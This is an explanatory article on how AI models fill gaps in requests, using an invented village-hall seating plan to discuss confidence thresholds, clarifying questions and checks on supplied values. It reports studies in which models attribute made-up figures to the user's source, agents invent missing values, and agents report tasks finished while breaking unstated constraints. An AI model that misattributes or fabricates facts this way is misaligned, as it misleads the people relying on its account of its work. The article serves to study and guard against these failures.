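3. It gives its confidence in each claim. For every claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of increasingly general versions, gives its confidence in each and keeps the most specific one above the threshold. If none qualifies, it drops the claim.
4. It combines the remaining claims into readable text.

The table applies this to the village hall, with made-up figures for confidence.

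| Claim | Confidence | Information |
|---|---|---|
| The hall is 8.0 m wide | 35% | 0.50 |
| The hall is 7 to 9 m wide | 70% | 0.15 |
| It is a medium-sized hall | 92% | 0.06 |
| No claim about its size | – | 0 |

With a threshold of 60%, the plan would give the range. At 85% it would describe the hall as "medium-sized", and at 95% it would leave out the size.

This works because each claim follows from the one above it. A hall 8.0 m wide is also between 7 and 9 m wide, so the range is at least as likely to be true as the single figure. The step to "medium-sized" is valid only if that term covers every width from 7 to 9 m. The confidences come from the model, though, and may be inaccurate.

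Goren and colleagues measure information by how far a claim narrows the possibilities:

information = 1 − log(number that fit the claim) / log(number of all such things)

In Wikidata, a public database, 20,313 of about 12.4 million people were born in London, so "born in London" has a score of 0.39. "Born in England" fits 135,340 people and has a score of 0.28. The hall figures are based on an assumed 10,000 halls, of which 100 are 8.0 m wide, 2,500 are between 7 and 9 m wide, and 6,000 are medium-sized. By this measure, replacing "8.0 m" with "between 7 and 9 m" loses 70% of the information.

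A higher threshold makes the answer more reliable but less informative. The researchers compared methods across all thresholds by plotting the share of false claims against the information kept and measuring the area under the curve, where a smaller area is better. Selective Abstraction reduced the area by an average of 20.7% for biographies and 13.2% for the other answers compared with deleting uncertain claims. The largest reduction was 35.6%, for GPT-5.2 on biographies. Compared with asking the model to rewrite each uncertain claim, the average reductions were 7.1% and 8.3%, so most of the benefit comes from generalising claims instead of deleting them, and less from the ordered series.

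A developer can set the threshold from a target error rate. For each claim in a set of test answers, software finds the lowest threshold at which the version kept is correct. It then chooses a single threshold high enough to make the required share of these claims correct. In the researchers' tests, error rates were usually close to the target. The method can't correct a false claim if the model is confident in it. If the model gave its default width a confidence of 95%, "8.0 m wide" would pass every threshold in the example.

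Later numbers in a seating plan depend on earlier ones, a difficulty that biographies seldom have. With chairs 0.5 m wide and 3.0 m of aisles, a hall 7 m wide takes 8 chairs in a row and one 9 m wide takes 12. Eight rows would therefore seat between 64 and 96 people, and the organisers still wouldn't know whether 80 will fit. If the software replaces the width of 8.0 m with "a medium-sized hall" but leaves "8 rows of 10 chairs" unchanged, the plan still depends on the deleted width, because the number of chairs can't be calculated from the new description.

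A range can also be invented. If the user never described the hall, "7 to 9 m wide" has no more support than "8.0 m wide". Goren and colleagues checked whether claims were true, and a vaguer claim is more likely to be true, but Epstein and colleagues' results suggest that the range may still be too narrow. Even "a medium-sized hall" is an unsupported claim about the building. The range is more useful as a condition: "You haven't given the hall's width. If it is between 7 and 9 m, each row will hold 8 to 12 chairs."

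## One seating plan checked from start to finish

The village organisers can compare the reply with their request and measure the hall, so they don't have to guess how certain the model was of its numbers. They asked for a seating plan for 80 people. The reply described a hall 12 m deep and 8 m wide, with 8 rows of 10 chairs.

### Where each number came from

They start by listing every number and object in the plan and searching the request for each one.

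| In the plan | Provenance | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 80 people | The request | Nothing |
| Hall 12 m deep | None | Measure it |
| Hall 8 m wide | None | Measure it |
| Chairs 0.5 m wide | None | Measure a row of them |
| Rows 0.9 m apart | None | Look up the required spacing |
| 3.0 m of aisles | The model's proposal | Look up the required width |
| 4.5 m of clear floor | The model's proposal | Decide what the event and the exits need |
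| 8 rows of 10, taking up 11.7 m | Calculated from the numbers above | Recalculate after measuring |
| 80 chairs | None | Compare with the caretaker's inventory |

The list covers only what the plan mentions. The reply has no doors, pillars or radiators, so the organisers have to add these themselves.

They should search their original message rather than rely on the model's account of it. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* reports that models sometimes attributed a made-up figure in the question to the source, writing "The passage states". A later reply about the hall could similarly attribute the 12 m to the organisers. If they paste the plan into a new conversation, the 12 m will be in their message, even though it came from the model.

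Asking the model to label its own sources is of limited help, because the labels show what to check but not which values are wrong. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) tested agents that turn engineering briefs into settings for design software. The agents' source tags flagged every wrong specification but also most of the right ones. Their free-text notes mentioned an assumption in five of six wrong specifications and in 19 of 41 right ones.

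### Ask, assume or measure

A model that lacks the hall's dimensions can reply with a request for them or with a stated assumption. Here the reply should be a request, because every row depends on the dimensions and the organisers can measure the hall in minutes.

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found that models can often recognise an ambiguous question when told to judge it, but rarely ask for clarification when told to answer it. Retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous. Attaching the hall's brochure might therefore discourage a model from asking about the width, even if the brochure doesn't give it. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes an earlier test in which agents tended to make up missing values for tool calls, and another in which ten models asked too few questions, especially late in a conversation.

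In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details such as places, dates and technical terms from research questions, then had three agents search the web and write reports. They measured how often the agents asked about the missing details, stated an assumption or didn't notice the problem. The table gives the results for one set of questions, ResearchQA, with all such details removed.

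| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Didn't notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| Tongyi-DR | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

The rates depend on the questions. On another question set, DeepResearch Bench, GPT-5.4 asked a question in 12.6% of runs and stated an assumption in 32.6%, while DR Tulu stated an assumption in 51.0%. A smaller model sorted the responses, and its labels closely matched the researchers' on a sample of 192.

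The reports didn't become significantly worse at citing sources that supported their claims, but they often answered a different question. In one example, the full question was about a drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. When the question didn't mention surgery, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Checking the citations wouldn't have revealed the problem.

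Stating an assumption didn't improve the reports. In three of the four conditions, runs with a stated assumption lost more quality than runs where the agent noticed nothing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice mainly the gaps that are hardest to fill, so this doesn't show that stating assumptions did harm. Nobody replied to the assumptions in this test, whereas the organisers could replace an assumed width with a measured one.

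### Asking for the right thing

A model that asks questions may still ask for the wrong information. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) deleted one or two details from tasks that agents could otherwise do, and let the agents question a simulated user who knew them. It tested models from 2025 on several kinds of task. Claude Opus 4.5 had three attempts at each of 100 tasks with software tools. It succeeded at least once on 47% of them when it couldn't ask questions, 78% when it could, and 100% when nothing was missing.

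GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 percentage points from asking questions on these tasks, but GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many. On coding tasks, Gemini 3 Flash never asked any.

Pu and colleagues also found that replacing a detail with a vague phrase lowered success more than deleting it. On office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 29.6% of the time when details were deleted and 19.2% when they were replaced with vague phrases. The researchers explain that a phrase such as "the file" often leads to a confident wrong assumption, whereas a deletion may be easier to notice. If this carries over to seating plans, describing the room as "our medium-sized hall" could be worse than not describing it.

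Huang and colleagues used logic problems to show that models underestimate how much information is missing. They also had the models choose the smallest set of facts that would settle each problem. When two facts were missing, no model chose correctly more than 40% of the time, and when three were missing, none exceeded 20%. Telling the models how many facts they needed helped only a little.

Models also often stopped asking questions too early. Continuing to ask mattered more than starting well, because a poor first question did little harm if the second was useful. If the model asks only for the width of the hall, the organisers should also give it the depth and the positions of the exits.

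### What a question costs

Too many questions can also make a planning tool useless. In the engineering study, one company's model corrected all six of its remaining misreadings when it was allowed to ask questions, but it also asked 45 questions about tasks that were fully specified. An engineer would have had to keep confirming what was in the brief.

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question by how much its answer should improve the result:

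value of asking = expected result of the best plan after the answer − expected result of the best plan now

The colour of the chairs has no value by this definition, because it doesn't affect the number of seats. The width of the hall has a high value because it determines the length of every row.

The researchers trained a small model to recover missing details by asking simulated users about them, then compared it with the untrained version in a study with 76 people. Each participant described a picture and answered questions so the system could recreate it. With the trained model, participants got closer matches after answering an average of 2.81 questions instead of 4.90. The questions were about 21 words longer, and participants read and wrote more in total, but rounds took an average of 440 seconds instead of 534. Seating plans may differ, since the study's participants could look up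 every answer in the picture.

A model also asks fewer questions when told that the user is busy. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to answer or that the user was a busy executive. Over 300 attempts, it asked the waiting user 266 questions, and the answers raised its average score for partial progress by 25.6 points. It asked the executive 124 questions, and the answers raised the score by 16.7 points. The extra 142 questions added only 8.9 points, so the model seems to have still asked the executive many of its more useful questions.

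For the hall, a rough calculation is enough. Suppose that measuring takes 10 minutes, while a hall that is too small leaves 30 people without seats and costs the organisers 10 minutes per person. Measuring saves time on average if:

chance that the hall is too small > 10 / (30 × 10) = 3.3%

The model has no information about this hall, so the chance is surely higher than that. An open assumption suits the chairs better, at least at first, because a typical width is probably close.

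### The capacity of the real hall

With the plan's own chairs, row spacing, aisles and clear floor, the number of seats depends only on the hall's width *W* and depth *D*, in metres:

seats = floor((W − 3.0)/0.5) × floor((D − 4.5)/0.9)

"Floor" means rounding down to a whole number, because a third of a row seats nobody. For the invented hall:

floor(5.0/0.5) × floor(7.5/0.9) = floor(10) × floor(8.33) = 10 × 8 = 80

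The organisers then measure the hall and find that it is 7.1 m wide and 10.4 m deep:

floor(4.1/0.5) × floor(5.9/0.9) = floor(8.2) × floor(6.56) = 8 × 6 = 48

That leaves 32 people without seats. The real hall has 23% less floor than the invented one but holds 40% fewer people, mainly because the aisles and the clear floor don't shrink with the hall.

By the same formula, seating all 80 people would take either 10 rows of 8 chairs in a hall 13.5 m deep or 6 rows of 14 chairs in a hall 10.0 m wide. Halving the aisles to 1.5 m would fit 11 chairs in a row, but 6 rows would still seat only 66 people. Reducing the clear floor from 4.5 m to 1.4 m would make room for 10 rows, but that might not leave enough space for a speaker and the exits. The organisers probably need a larger hall or two sittings.

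Software should do this calculation in whole millimetres. In a hall exactly 11.7 m deep, 8 rows fit, but many programs calculate 11.7 − 4.5 as slightly less than 7.2 and would round down to 7 rows.

### Which measurement matters most

The width of the invented hall matters most because the chairs and aisles fill it exactly. If the hall were 10 cm narrower, each of the 8 rows would lose a chair and the capacity would fall from 80 people to 72, whereas reducing the length by 30 cm would not change the capacity.

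The real hall has a little more slack. The table shows how far each measurement could change, with the others fixed, without affecting the number of seats.

| Measurement | Value used | Seats fall from 48 if it is | Seats rise if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall width | 7.1 m | below 7.0 m (to 42) | at least 7.5 m (to 54) |
| Hall depth | 10.4 m | below 9.9 m (to 40) | at least 10.8 m (to 56) |
| Chair width | 50 cm | above 51.25 cm (to 42) | at most 45.5 cm (to 54) |
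| Row spacing | 90 cm | above 98.3 cm (to 40) | at most 84.2 cm (to 56) |

The width is still tighter than the depth, so the organisers should measure it at the narrowest point. A radiator that sticks out 15 cm could leave no room for one column of 6 seats.

The assumed chair width matters too, because chairs 52 cm wide would also reduce the total to 42. The organisers can check this by setting out one row of eight chairs and measuring whether 3.0 m remains for the aisles.

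### Rules that the request left out

Even 48 may be too many. Local regulations set minimum widths for aisles and exits, and may also limit row spacing and the number of people in the room. If they required a total aisle width of 3.2 m instead of 3.0 m, each row would lose a chair and the total would fall to 42. The organisers have to check the rules that apply to their hall, because a figure the model gives without looking it up could be invented or come from another country.

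A missing rule is easy to overlook because the work can continue without it. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a folder, and removed different kinds of information. They tested five models, each with four *harnesses* (the software that manages a model's context and tools). The table gives the share of runs that finished the task, kept to its constraints, or did both.

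| Information missing | Finished | Kept to the constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which data to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints, such as which files are off limits | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the agents weren't told the constraints, they finished slightly more tasks than with full instructions, but every finished run broke the constraints. This shows that a finished result is no evidence that an agent followed the rules. It doesn't measure carelessness, because the agents were scored on rules that nobody had told them.

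Answering the agents' questions would have helped little when the constraints were missing, because agents rarely asked about them. Nobody answered questions during the test, so the researchers estimated the effect by replacing the result of each run in which an agent asked with that agent's average result on the full task. The share of runs that did both rose from zero to 3.2% when the constraints were missing, and from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing. Agents using one software harness asked questions in 26.6% of runs with unclear or missing information, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% for the other three harnesses.

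*AM-BENCH* recommends that users state their constraints and goals first. In a new request, the organisers should therefore include the required aisle width and exit positions along with the hall's dimensions.

### The cheapest check for each error

Other kinds of error need other checks, and each check has gaps.

| Error | Cheapest effective check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A missing value supplied | Search the original request and sources for it | Facts missing from both the request and the plan; errors in the source |
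| An answer about a missing drawing | Count the attachments, or ask again without the drawing | A drawing of the wrong building; common values that match by chance |
| Equipment that isn't there | Compare the plan with the inventory | Real objects put to the wrong use; an outdated inventory |
| A dimension misread | Compare it with the drawing, including its end points | Changes to the building since the drawing |
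| A layout that doesn't fit | Run a geometric check in code | Wrong room dimensions; the wrong number of chairs |
| A place that doesn't exist | Find it on a reliable map, or phone someone nearby | Closures and opening hours |
| A measurement never taken | Compare it with the tool log | Totals calculated from incomplete data |
| A number with no source to compare | Ask several times, and change the size of the audience | A default the model gives every time |
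| A rule nobody mentioned | Look up the local regulations | Conditions specific to the building, such as a blocked exit |
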